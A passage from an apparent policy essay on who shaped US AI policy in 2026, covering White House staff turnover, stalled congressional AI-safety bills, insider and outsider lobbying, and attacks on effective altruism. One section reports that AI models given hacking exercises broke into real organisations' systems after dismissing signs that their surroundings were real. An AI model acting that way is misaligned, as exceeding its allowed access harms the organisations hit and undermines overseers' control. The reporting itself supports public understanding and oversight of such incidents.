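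The contrast with 2023 also suggests that the pattern is specific to this White House, where the feud with Anthropic and the president's reliance on people he knows both worked against outside experts. A different president could reverse it. In 2026, someone worried about frontier models might have achieved more by explaining them to Bessent's staff, or to the bankers who talk to his staff, than by running CAISI, but the resulting policy would have focused on the dangers that bankers recognise.

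### Stopping an order and getting one signed

The events of May fit Lerner's view that it is easier to lobby against a policy than for one. Cairncross's office had spent weeks on the draft and had to satisfy several companies, while Sacks only had to make the president doubt it for an afternoon. An executive order is especially easy to stop this way because it depends on one person's signature, whereas stopping a bill requires influencing a committee or a majority.

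The block was also quite weak, since it lasted twelve days and most of the policy survived. The effect of Sacks's later opposition to a new regulator is harder to assess. The administration chose self-policing later that month, but Trump needed little persuading to avoid regulation.

Outsiders could sometimes help bring about a restriction too. Amazon's complaint reached Bessent before Lutnick acted against Anthropic, although that doesn't prove the complaint caused the controls. In both cases, the outsider asked for something the administration was already inclined to do. The June order came closest to a success against Trump's inclinations, and the people who secured it, Wiles and Bessent, worked for him and could keep raising the subject.

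### Jobs held at one person's pleasure

For eight months, according to The Information's *White House Moves to Fill 'Void' on AI and Cyber Policy*, Wiles was the White House's "undisputed AI wrangler", coordinating the departments and agencies working on AI. By 20 November she had left and Stephen Miller was chief of staff. Cairncross was leaving too. Miller had reportedly pushed him out, arguing that he lacked the credentials for the job (Matishak, 2026, *Cyber Director Cairncross out as White House resets cyber leadership*). *Trump's cyber chief is leaving before Democrats take over the Senate* (Isenstadt and Curi, 2026) gives a more polite reason, which could also be true, that he wanted to leave Trump time to get a successor confirmed before January.

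The Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, was first named as acting cyber director. Days later the White House decided that intelligence chief Jay Clayton would run the cyber office, on top of his work on intelligence and AI, while Davies waited for the Senate to confirm her (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office*). Sabin (2026), in *Trump's cyber leadership shake-up comes at a critical moment*, notes that threats from AI were mounting at the time.

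| Person | Post | Departure | Who took over the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| David Sacks | White House AI czar | Early 2026 | Clayton, from October |
| Collin Burns | Director of CAISI | April, within days | Chris Fall |
| Sriram Krishnan | White House AI adviser | Planned for the end of June | Ryan Baasch, an economic aide |
| Chris Fall | Director of CAISI | July | Arvind Raman, as acting director |
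| Susie Wiles | Chief of staff | By 20 November | Stephen Miller, as chief of staff |
| Sean Cairncross | National cyber director | November | Clayton, in the interim |

Not all of these people were forced out. Krishnan had planned his departure, and Sacks kept his access to Trump after he left, which made his call in May possible. Several of the most influential officials, including Bessent, Lutnick and Kratsios, were still in office in October. Senate confirmation, which a national cyber director needs, did not protect Cairncross.

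Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, wants Congress to make CAISSI permanent. That would make the unit harder to abolish but wouldn't necessarily keep its director in office or its reports public. The officials who were supposed to move to the White House in October had a more immediate problem, because one of the two men they were to report to was leaving within six weeks. A company or campaign group that had spent the year building a relationship with Wiles's office also had to start again with Miller's.

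## How far did incidents and outside pressure move lawmakers in 2026?

In the summer of 2026, AI models being tested broke into the systems of real organisations, and in September some of the people who build such models warned publicly that AI could wipe out humanity. The alarm affected what members of Congress were willing to propose much more than what they could pass. They responded with letters, bills and weeks of negotiation, but by 4 December they had passed no law on frontier models.

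### The incidents and the warnings

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases the company disclosed between 30 July and 9 September. Testers had given models hacking exercises and told them the targets were simulated, but a setup mistake had left the models connected to the internet, and they broke into real systems. CNN and *The Indian Express* reported that Meta and Google had confirmed similar break-ins by their own models.

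The incidents fit most of Birkland's definition of a potential focusing event, because they were sudden, unusual and suggested that something worse could happen. They fit less well on timing, because officials and the public learned of them from the developers, who had already had time to prepare an account of the cause. Anthropic blamed both the faulty setup and the models, which had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. People who stress the setup will want better-run tests, while those who stress the models' behaviour will want someone outside the company to have control over the models.

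On 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other campaign groups, from Consumer Reports to the conservative Institute for Family Studies, wrote to the leaders of the Senate. They argued that the incidents and the whistleblowers' accounts "demand a strong response". They wanted the government to set binding safety standards, independent auditors to examine models, and Congress to leave states free to go further.

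The warnings from inside the industry had begun in July, when more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including some chief executives, signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. In September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning about extinction, and other current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI spoke out.

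It is hard to tell whether the incidents or the warnings did more to move Congress. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) dates several new bipartisan efforts to the week after the employees went public. The first break-ins had been public for almost six weeks by then, which suggests that the warnings mattered more. But Congress spends most of August away from Washington, so early September was members' first good chance to respond to either.

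Some observers thought Congress was overreacting. In *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, Wimbish and Dayen (2026) asked why anyone should panic when the government could use existing laws. They also suggested that Anthropic and OpenAI might have financial reasons to want a slowdown, because both were spending heavily. President Trump also wrote that the government already had "tremendous" power over AI companies. Lutnick's export controls in June show that officials could act against a model without a new statute. But an export control only helps against a model that officials already know about, and it doesn't make a company test its models or report a break-in.

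### Bills that were waiting for a vote

Most of the bills that members promoted in September were older than the incidents. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, had introduced theirs in September 2025. It would direct the Energy Department to test advanced models for dangers such as loss of control. In July 2026 Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, also from different parties, proposed that the largest developers keep a working "kill switch". Their bill would also make developers preserve forensic records after a failure, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu.

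The broadest proposal came from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. They published a 269-page draft in June and introduced its core as the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, a week before Anthropic's first disclosure. *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that seven weeks from draft to bill is fast for Congress.

The FRONTIER Act was partly a response to an earlier event, the April announcement of Mythos's hacking abilities. LawAI, a legal research institute, writes that Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat to support a bill that would override state AI laws. Trahan has written that the announcement led her to join him. This is a fairly clear case of coupling: Obernolte already had a proposal, and Mythos's abilities were a serious enough problem for a Democrat to accept a condition that her party disliked.

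The bill mainly addressed much larger harms than those of the summer. *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) defines a catastrophic risk as one of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. None of the disclosed break-ins caused nearly that much harm. As with thalidomide, the break-ins alarmed people about a danger somewhat different from the one the bill addressed.

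In September Hawley and Blumenthal asked congressional leaders for a vote on their bill, arguing that the break-ins had removed "lingering doubts" about what AI agents could do. Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, planned to seek unanimous consent on 16 September for a kill switch that AI companies would control, according to *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Unanimous consent lets the Senate pass a bill without a recorded vote, but a single objection stops it. Kennedy said he didn't know whether anyone would object, and he thought a larger AI bill would be "impossible" before the election. No law followed, and kill switches were still among the proposals awaiting action in December, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026).

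The most promising talks were in the Senate, because they involved people who could schedule a vote. Majority leader John Thune was working on a bill with Democrat Amy Klobuchar and Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce a bipartisan bill within a week. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft from Senate negotiators that would require companies to take reasonable care to prevent harm, let the government stop a release, and override state AI laws.

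Bipartisan Senate talks on AI safety had stalled by 29 September. Cruz said that the two parties had not agreed and that his committee could not take up a bill until after the election (Everett and Gold 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). In the House, 11 AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the floor by 17 September, and the House was about to leave for six weeks (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

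### Why the alarm did not produce a law

In Kingdon's terms, the problem stream was stronger than ever before. Members of both parties described frontier models as a danger the government should deal with, which almost none of the official documents Schiff studied had done. McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, also found lawmakers more willing to regulate, although he expected slow progress.

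The policy stream had plenty of proposals, possibly too many. According to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026), members had introduced dozens of AI bills, some of them to promote the industry. The safety bills differed on basic points. Hawley and Blumenthal wanted the Energy Department to test models, Trahan preferred the Commerce Department, and Lieu and Moran wanted the Department of Homeland Security to have the power to order shutdowns. A finished draft gave an official less of an advantage in September because so many others had one too.

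The politics stream was the main obstacle. A proposal needs a leader who will assemble a majority for it, and House Speaker Mike Johnson did not want that role. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) quotes him as saying of AI companies, "They can self-police, they can self-regulate." Thune supported a bill but doubted it would make any progress. On the same day, Republicans did not discuss AI regulation in depth at their weekly policy lunch, according to several senators. Even if a bill had passed both chambers, Trump could have vetoed it.

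The parties also disagreed about state law. Most Senate bills need 60 votes, so Republicans needed Democratic support. Many Republicans wanted a national law to replace state rules, but Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, refused to give up state laws for a weak federal standard. In the theory, this kind of bargaining belongs to the second stage, the decision window. The break-ins had made members want to act, but had given neither side a reason to accept the other's position on state law.

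A few more technical advisers in congressional offices would probably not have changed the outcome, because Congress already had enough legislative text and enough people who understood the problem. Someone with access to Johnson or Trump might have changed it, though months of discussion among Trump's own officials had not changed what he said in public.

People in and around Congress disagreed about whether a policy window was open, and they meant different things by it. In July Representative Scott Peters, a Democrat who co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, said in a press release from the Office of Rep. Obernolte that the window was closing. In mid-September Everett and Gold called it "essentially shut" until the midterms, referring to the days left on the calendar. A month later Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, wrote that it felt "wide open",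 referring to how ready politicians were to consider strong rules.

### What the December bills would do

The election on 3 November gave Democrats control of both chambers of Congress from January. Within a month, members had put forward three substantial proposals. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them in Transformer, a newsletter that favours strong AI rules. All three would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

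| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | Revised FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Representatives Beyer and Jacobs (Democrats) and Maloy (Republican) | Senator Schiff (Democrat) | Representative Trahan (Democrat) |
| Who tests models | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Independent organisations | Independent organisations |
| Who can block a release | The Commerce Secretary | The government, because every advanced model needs its approval first | The government, but without binding federal safety standards |
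| Do stronger state laws survive? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The SAFE AI Act goes furthest on testing because it covers models a company uses internally as well as those it releases. Covering internal use matters because models did damage over the summer before their release. The Act would also let the regulator limit how fast a company's models gain new capabilities and require human oversight of AI research. MONITOR is stricter about permission, since a model would need approval even if nobody had found a problem with it. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect put the administration's current approach into law. The administration was already going further by other means, and its Super Intelligence Force had just told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December.

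The successive versions of the FRONTIER Act best show how opinion in Congress moved. The June draft would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). ARI criticised the July bill for overriding state laws immediately and permanently, while the federal system of outside assessors would take years to set up. It also objected that developers would still decide whether to release a dangerous model. The revised bill addresses both objections by preserving stronger state laws and allowing the government to block a release.

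This was a large change in five months, but Obernolte, who had co-led the original bill, had not formally joined the new one. Trahan said they were still talking. SAFE was the only one of the three bills with a Republican sponsor, so although the bills were stronger than their predecessors, they were in some ways further from 60 votes. Members can also be bolder in December of an election year, because they risk very little by sponsoring a bill that has no chance of passing.

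The sponsors of SAFE connect it with the incidents. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Jacobs, 2026), Sara Jacobs complains that companies write their own rules while their models hack other companies, and Don Beyer mentions "recent AI incidents". Such statements are weak evidence of what changed anyone's mind, because politicians mention whatever is in the news. Trahan's account of Mythos is more convincing because she accepted a condition that her own party disliked.

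None of the three proposals was close to becoming law on 4 December. SAFE was still a discussion draft, published two days earlier. Any bill that Congress doesn't pass by 3 January lapses, and its sponsors must reintroduce it. In the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI's Worst Harms* (2026), Democrats argue that the growth of AI demands action. But they will need Republican votes in the Senate, and either Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers to override his veto.

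The SAFE AI Act also includes a delay. The Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers almost at once, but most other measures would take effect 18 months after the bill became law. If Trump signed it in April 2027, companies would have until October 2028 to comply with most of it. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the bill's biggest weakness.

### Places that didn't need a new window

American states kept passing AI laws while Congress debated. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that they did so even though the Trump administration had been trying to remove regulation it considered burdensome. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counts three states with frontier AI laws by October: California, New York and Illinois. All three laws cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

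The Illinois legislature passed its AI bill weeks before the first disclosure of a break-in, so the summer's incidents didn't prompt it. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, from the privacy think tank FPF, was written around the time of Obernolte and Trahan's June draft and mentions that the Illinois bill had already passed. Legislators there could build on the laws that California and New York had passed in 2025, and a state bill doesn't need the support of the Speaker of the House or the president. The alarm over Mythos in April may also have helped.

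In the states that already had laws, incidents raised questions about enforcement instead. California's SB 53 had been in force since January. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) argues that the choices California makes in implementing the law will affect how other governments deal with AI. Officials little known outside Sacramento make those choices, so access to those officials may now be worth more than access to another legislator.

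The European Union was in a similar position but could impose larger penalties. On 2 August, three days after Anthropic's first disclosure, the European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can evaluate a model, restrict its sale, and fine a company up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they contained and tested their models. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

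The planned investigations needed no new vote in Brussels because legislators had already won it in 2023 and 2024, when the danger was still hypothetical and ChatGPT was the reason for paying attention. The investigations are a further point against Leicht's view that the first window opened too early.

European officials may still find that the law doesn't cover the incident. Some lawyers argue that the act's research exemption applies to the kind of testing that went wrong. If they are right, the Commission has strong powers over models on the market but little power over tests done before release. A company that wanted to avoid an investigation would then have good reason to hire someone who knows how legislators drafted the exemption.

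### Voters and campaign money

In the United States, people outside government pressured lawmakers mostly through elections and opinion polls. Before the incidents, Democrats had begun tying AI bills to voters' worries about their communities, as PYMNTS's *Democrats Roll Out Wave of AI Bills as Voter Concerns Mount* (2026) reported in June. In a Quinnipiac poll that Newsweek cites, 91% of Americans wanted safety guardrails for AI and 74% said they didn't trust the leaders of AI companies.

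The 91% figure is better evidence that supporting AI rules had become politically safe than that opposing or ignoring them had become risky. Voters can agree with a policy without choosing a candidate because of it. Polls have for years found that around nine in ten Americans support background checks on all gun buyers, yet Congress has not required them. "Guardrails" could also mean anything from a warning label to a ban.

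The industry and its critics both spent money on the midterms. Leading the Future, a political committee whose backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started in 2025 with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation. Anthropic gave $20 million in early 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want AI safeguards. The national result doesn't show whose spending was effective, because Leading the Future backs candidates from both parties and many factors unrelated to AI would have helped Democrats win seats in a midterm under a Republican president.

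This kind of money may have most of its effect before anyone votes. An AI committee's $100 million can discourage a member of Congress from sponsoring a bill even if the committee spends nothing in that member's district, like the warning to a California legislator about tweets on gun control. A rival committee can reduce the fear by promising to help the member.

Some members were already looking to the 2028 presidential race. In a December Transformer series on AI in that race, Moran argued that Republicans who want to win should answer voters' worries with safeguards, and Trahan argued that Democrats couldn't wait until 2028 to deliver them. Both had AI bills to promote, so neither was neutral. Still, whatever Johnson thinks about extinction, he has to take seriously a fellow Republican's argument that AI rules win votes.

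### The votes on data centres

Local ballot measures were the most direct form of outside pressure in 2026. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) cites CNBC's count of 41 measures in ten states on 3 November, most of which went against the data center industry. According to Capital B, the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota.

These voters didn't need access to anybody because the decision was theirs, but they were deciding only whether to restrict construction. Opponents of data centres talked mostly about electricity bills, water and air pollution. A town that refuses a data centre has no power to require anyone to test a model, and the developer can build somewhere else. If enough towns refuse, computing power may become more expensive and AI progress may slow a little as a side effect.

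The votes may matter more as a signal to politicians, whose aides often misjudge public opinion. Losses in nearly all of 41 local votes are harder for an aide to dismiss than a poll. But politicians may respond to the anger about electricity bills with a law on those bills, which would not give AI safety campaigners what they want.

### Briefing legislators one at a time

Campaign groups also met legislators directly, and the London-based group ControlAI did so on an unusual scale. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2025), its policy adviser Leticia García Martínez describes meetings with more than 70 British parliamentarians between late 2024 and May 2025. About a third were from the House of Commons, a similar share from the House of Lords, and the rest from the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. She found that very few were up to date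 on AI and its risks. By December 2025, more than 100 parliamentarians had publicly supported ControlAI's call for binding rules on the most powerful systems.

The meetings suggest that access is easier to get than Kalla and Broockman's experiment with congressional offices implies. ControlAI's staff held no government posts, but they explained a subject that worried legislators but few understood. British parliamentarians also have far fewer staff than members of Congress, so an outsider with a clear briefing faces less competition.

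The effect of the briefings is less clear. Legislators give up very little by signing a statement, and a backbencher or a peer can't make the government introduce a bill. Labour had promised rules on frontier models before the 2024 election, but British ministers had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025. ControlAI's supporters would become much more useful if a policy window opened, because a minister who needed votes would know of a hundred legislators to ask.

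In the United States, outsiders helped shape the text of bills. Peters credited "researchers, experts, and civil society advocates" with improving the FRONTIER Act between June and July, and Beyer said in November that he was still seeking comments on SAFE from experts and safety leaders. ARI and its allies had asked for government standards, mandatory independent audits and a federal floor that states could exceed. SAFE contains versions of all three, though government staff would do the testing instead of independent auditors.

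That match doesn't prove influence. The day before the campaigners sent their letter, Cantwell told the Senate she wanted strong federal standards and independent testing, and she already opposed overriding state laws in exchange for anything weaker. The groups may have persuaded some members or asked for what sympathetic Democrats already intended to do. ARI's objections to the July bill are slightly better evidence of influence, because they came before Trahan changed the same provisions.

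### Whether pressure replaced access

The response to a leaked bill offers some evidence of how far public pressure can make up for a lack of access. Anthropic had been circulating a draft AI bill among lawmakers, and Politico published it on 16 October. Hashim judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make a dangerous model legally harder to stop. Other safety advocates were furious. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by 20 October the company had said it would revise the draft.

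The advocates got this promise within four days without taking part in the private conversations. However, they had the chance only because somebody, presumably with access to the draft, leaked it. Anthropic was also an unusual target because it tells the public and its own staff that it puts safety first, so criticism from safety advocates hurts its reputation. A company not known for safety could have ignored them.

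Pressure on Congress worked more slowly and relied on insiders at every step. Campaigners, employees and voters gave members reasons to act, but Trahan, Beyer and their staff wrote the bills, and Johnson decided what the House would vote on. Only the local ballot measures required no insider access, because voters decided them directly.

The election did change who will make those decisions. From January, Democrats will choose the committee chairs and set the agenda in both chambers, so Cantwell's objections will matter more and Johnson's less. Lieu had already suggested to his party's leaders that a Democratic House set up a bipartisan select committee on AI. The committee would need staff who understand frontier models, and its chair would probably start by asking people the sponsors of the 2026 bills already know.

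## What does access cost those who have it?

Officials choose whom they consult and can stop calling someone who embarrasses them. People with access therefore have reasons to keep quiet in public and to ask for less than they want. Political scientists studied this exchange of restraint for access for decades before AI policy existed.

### Insider groups and outsider groups

In 1978 the British political scientist Wyn Grant divided pressure groups into insider groups, which the government treats as legitimate and consults regularly, and outsider groups, which it doesn't. *Policy Networks and the Distinction Between Insider and Outsider Groups*, by Marsh, Toke and colleagues, credits him with the distinction and applies it to the Countryside Alliance, which defended fox hunting. Most members of an insider group have access to the government but hold no post in it.

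An insider group gets early notice of the government's plans and a chance to comment on drafts. In return, it supplies information, keeps what it hears confidential and limits its requests to things ministers might grant. A farmers' union that attacked the agriculture minister every week would probably see fewer drafts.

Some groups accept the constraints of access before they have it. According to History Learning Site, outsider groups that hope for a change in the political climate often work closely with the opposition and abide by the "rules of the game". Others have officials' sympathy but aren't invited in, because officials think these groups have little to offer. Groups that reject the political system altogether don't want access, so they don't need to moderate what they say.

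Maloney, Jordan and McLaughlin (1994), in *Interest Groups and Public Policy*, pointed out that people using Grant's terms often confused a group's strategy, which the group chooses, with its status, which officials decide. They also distinguished consultation from bargaining and negotiation, and found that a few groups had a privileged position while many more had less influence. A charity could give up public protest for ten years and get only invitations to comment in return.

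In *Pressure Politics* (2004), Grant thought his distinction between insider and outsider groups still had some validity, partly because traditional insider groups still had advantages. In *Challenging the insider outsider approach to advocacy* (2023), Wagner, Ocelík and colleagues argue that a group's tactics also depend on whom it works with and whose beliefs it shares. Large companies may not have to choose between insider and outsider tactics. Anthropic fought the Pentagon in public early in 2026 and still got a meeting with the White House chief of staff in April, because officials needed to know about Mythos.

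### What the Tennessee Valley Authority gave away

The US government set up the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) in 1933 to build dams and sell cheap electricity in a poor part of the South. In *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949), the sociologist Philip Selznick described how the TVA dealt with local institutions that might have opposed it. It handed its farm programme to the region's agricultural colleges, which had close ties to the Farm Bureau, a lobby dominated by better-off farmers. Selznick called this co-optation, in which an organisation brings outsiders into its policy-making to avert a threat to its stability.

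The TVA kept local support for public electricity, but the agricultural interests it had bargained with turned it against other federal agencies that were trying to help poor farmers. They also got it to abandon a policy of buying wide strips of land around its reservoirs for public use.

The colleges did well because they had something the TVA needed and could have made trouble for it. Selznick also described co-optation in which newcomers share responsibility for decisions without any power over them. *Power Relations across Organizations and Fields* (2021) stresses this side of his work, in which leaders invite others to share power while trying to preserve their own. A researcher on an advisory board that can't change anything is in this position. The government can cite her name to defend the policy, and she gets nothing in return.

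*Power Plays*, a later history of the TVA, puts more weight on political conflict and "ruthless domination" in the agency's early years, so Selznick may have overestimated how much the bargain with the colleges explains. His case is still a useful warning about bargaining strength. AI companies have models that the government wants to test, much as the colleges had farmers' loyalty. But an AI safety adviser usually has only her knowledge, which the government can ignore with little immediate consequence.

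### Silence and smaller demands

James Thomson worked on East Asia in the State Department and the White House until 1966. In "How Could Vietnam Happen?", published in *The Atlantic* in 1968, he described an "effectiveness trap" that kept doubters quiet. An official would let one decision pass to have influence over the next, and since another decision was always coming, there was always a reason to stay silent.

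Those who did object could become ineffective. According to Thomson, President Johnson greeted his aide Bill Moyers at one meeting with "Well, here comes Mr. Stop-the-Bombing." Everyone present could feel they had heard the other side, and the bombing continued. Thomson was explaining his own conduct as well as his colleagues', so he may have overstated how hard the trap was to escape, but nothing in his account is specific to Vietnam.

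In AI policy, the people who know most may be the ones who have to keep quiet. By November 2026 the government's testing unit had published nothing for months, and the former officials who spoke to the Associated Press about its situation did so anonymously. If one of its testers had found something alarming during that time, she could have told her superiors, but there was no public report in which she could explain it.

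Officials also scale back their proposals before anyone objects. An adviser who expects the minister to reject a licensing scheme may suggest voluntary tests instead. Researchers can compare a first draft with the final law, but they can't see ideas that were never written down. The known cases, such as the review period that fell from 90 days to 30 in Trump's June order, therefore probably understate how much access reduces what people ask for. Some of this restraint is good judgement, because a proposal has to be adopted to protect anyone.

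### Depending on one funder or one party

AI safety groups rely heavily on one source of money. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Redwood Research, a non-profit that investigated how OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, has a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). She puts the next wave of funding at $40 billion a year and says it depends on two stock market listings. If Redwood's future grants depended on AI companies' share prices, it would have trouble convincing a sceptical senator that it is fair to the companies it examines, even if it is.

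Relying on one party is risky too, though parties are less uniform than they look from outside. *Inside 'the Most Brutal Fight in Washington'* (Mitchell, 2026) describes four camps on the American right that were competing for Trump's attention in January: supporters of rapid AI development, populists worried about jobs, campaigners for families, and people worried about China. Steve Bannon, a populist and former White House strategist, complained that the White House technology office was "basically captive" to Silicon Valley. An AI safety advocate who gave up on Republicans when Trump revoked Biden's order would have overlooked three groups of possible allies. But those groups had less access than the supporters of rapid development, so working with them was not a quick way to reach the White House.

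People who want to be able to work for either party may have to withhold support from candidates they agree with, years before they apply for a job or have any access. When the researcher Eric Neyman urged readers in 2025 to donate to the congressional campaign of Alex Bores, the New York legislator behind the RAISE Act, he warned them that donations are public. A gift to a Democrat could count against someone who later wanted a job in a Republican administration.

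### Years spent waiting

On the odds assumed earlier, the hypothetical adviser would wait more than four years on average for a policy window to open.

Suppose someone could earn $400,000 a year at an AI company but takes a government job at $105,000, the base salary of most Horizon fellows. Over five years she gives up nearly $1.5 million before tax, enough to pay 14 such fellows for a year. Her knowledge of AI models also goes out of date while she waits for a policy window, unlike her knowledge of budgets and committees.

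An insider can use the years of waiting for a policy window to get colleagues used to an idea or fix small problems that never make the news. But those benefits have to be worth something by themselves, because she may never get the ones she is waiting for.

### What the law allows officials to do

The Hatch Act of 1939 bars American federal employees from campaigning for a party at work or using their authority to influence an election. Other rules stop agencies from spending public money to urge voters to support a bill. A government AI tester can answer a senator's questions about dangerous models, but she can't spend her working day organising a letter-writing campaign for a law that would make her unit permanent.

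The US Constitution gives a government employee limited protection if her superiors punish her for a blunt memo. In *Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment doesn't protect what public employees say as part of their official duties. Whistleblower laws cover some disclosures of danger or wrongdoing, but not ordinary disagreement about policy.

Federal law bars officials from matters in which they have a financial interest. A researcher who joins the government from an AI company may have to sell her shares or stay out of the decisions it hired her to work on. If she was senior enough, she may be unable to lobby her old agency for a year after she leaves.

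Most of these limits exist for good reasons, and AI safety advocates would want them to apply to someone from an AI company. Their main drawback for a movement is that no one can be an official and a campaigner at the same time, so when it sends its best explainers into government, it loses them as public advocates.

### The attacks on effective altruism

In September 2026, after several AI company leaders called for slower development, the Trump administration publicly attacked effective altruism. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reports that the Pentagon posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". Emil Michael, one of the Pentagon's most senior officials, said the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology. David Sacks spoke of a "Doomer Industrial Complex". *P(doom)* (Mathur, 2026) reports that on 16 September an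 account linked to the Pentagon posted that the United States "will NEVER be an effective altruist country". *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) describes the posts as part of a campaign to cast effective altruists as the enemy.

The most detailed charges came in a memo that circulated in the White House. Curi and Caputo (*Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*, 2026) say a Trump political adviser from outside the White House wrote it. The adviser claimed that effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline", named Dario Amodei as one of the network's builders, and accused the movement of putting "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families".

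Parts of this were true. Effective altruists had funded AI safety work for years, and Scribner cites *Time*'s finding that Anthropic's early staff and funders had deep ties to the movement. Amodei's sister Daniela, the company's president, is married to Holden Karnofsky, who once led Open Philanthropy. Some effective altruists do worry about shrimp. The administration was also right that there was a political difference. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) reports a 2024 survey in which 70% of effective altruists leaned left.

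The larger claim, that this network produced the alarm about AI, is much weaker. Curi and Caputo note that Sam Altman and Elon Musk had also called for slowing down, and neither takes instructions from effective altruists. The memo's writer also listed abortion, veganism and rights for "digital minds" without tying any of them directly to Amodei.

Other critics alleged that the summer's warnings were a coordinated operation. Crozier (2026), in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, pointed to the groups' backers. Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, argued that Coxon had feared AI long before he joined the companies and that his resignation was part of a planned media effort, but accepted that his fear seemed "heartfelt". If Coxon had held these views for years, reports of a sudden change of heart were misleading,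 but his warning was no less sincere.

Wang (2026), in *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, examined the July statement signed by more than 1,300 AI company employees. Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped to organise it, and Wang traced their leaders and funders to effective altruism through old jobs, donations and forum accounts. These links show that people who knew each other worked together, which is how most campaigns start, but not that the signatories were insincere. Wang's own timeline also counts against the idea that the campaign created the alarm. OpenAI and Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 21 July, and Representative Ted Lieu cited it two days later when he introduced his kill-switch bill, both before the statement came out on 28 July.

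Those under attack responded in different ways. Anthropic's leaders kept their distance, as Daniela Amodei had in 2025 when she told *Wired*, "I don't identify with that terminology." eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) reports that Zachary Robinson, head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, conceded that the movement's ideas were "just strange enough" for people to misunderstand. He added that global health had long received much more of its money than AI. Sjir Hoeijmakers of the charity platform Giving What We Can thought it was good that the movement had no leader, even if "sometimes the story doesn't get told".

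The philosopher Peter Singer was more combative. In *The critics of the effective altruism movement don’t understand it* (2026), he wrote that donors had directed $1.4 billion to charities expected to save more than 340,000 lives, while the administration had cut foreign aid. He also said effective altruists had "inspired leaders at AI labs" to call for a slower pace. That claim is awkward for Anthropic, which has tried to distance itself from the movement, because critics were complaining about roughly this kind of influence.

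The movement also had critics on the left. In *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, Gyauch-Lewis (2026) argued that Silicon Valley's elite had embraced the movement to justify oligarchy.

It is hard to say how much the attacks reduced access. Officials had advised against a meeting between Amodei and Trump months before the memo, because Amodei was "a little too weird" for the president, and Burns had lost his job at the testing unit in April. In Congress, the December bills were stronger than the summer ones, and one had a Republican sponsor. Forlini cites a *Politico* poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. The damage may fall mostly on individuals, such as a fellow in a Republican office who may now have to answer questions about shrimp welfare despite never having thought about it.

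AI governance researcher Richard Ngo anticipated this kind of reaction in *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* (2024), where he called the AI safety community "structurally power-seeking". He meant that it raised money, placed people in government and sought influence over AI companies, not that its members were selfish. Outsiders who saw only this pattern, he argued, would naturally feel threatened. He recommended giving more weight to legitimacy.

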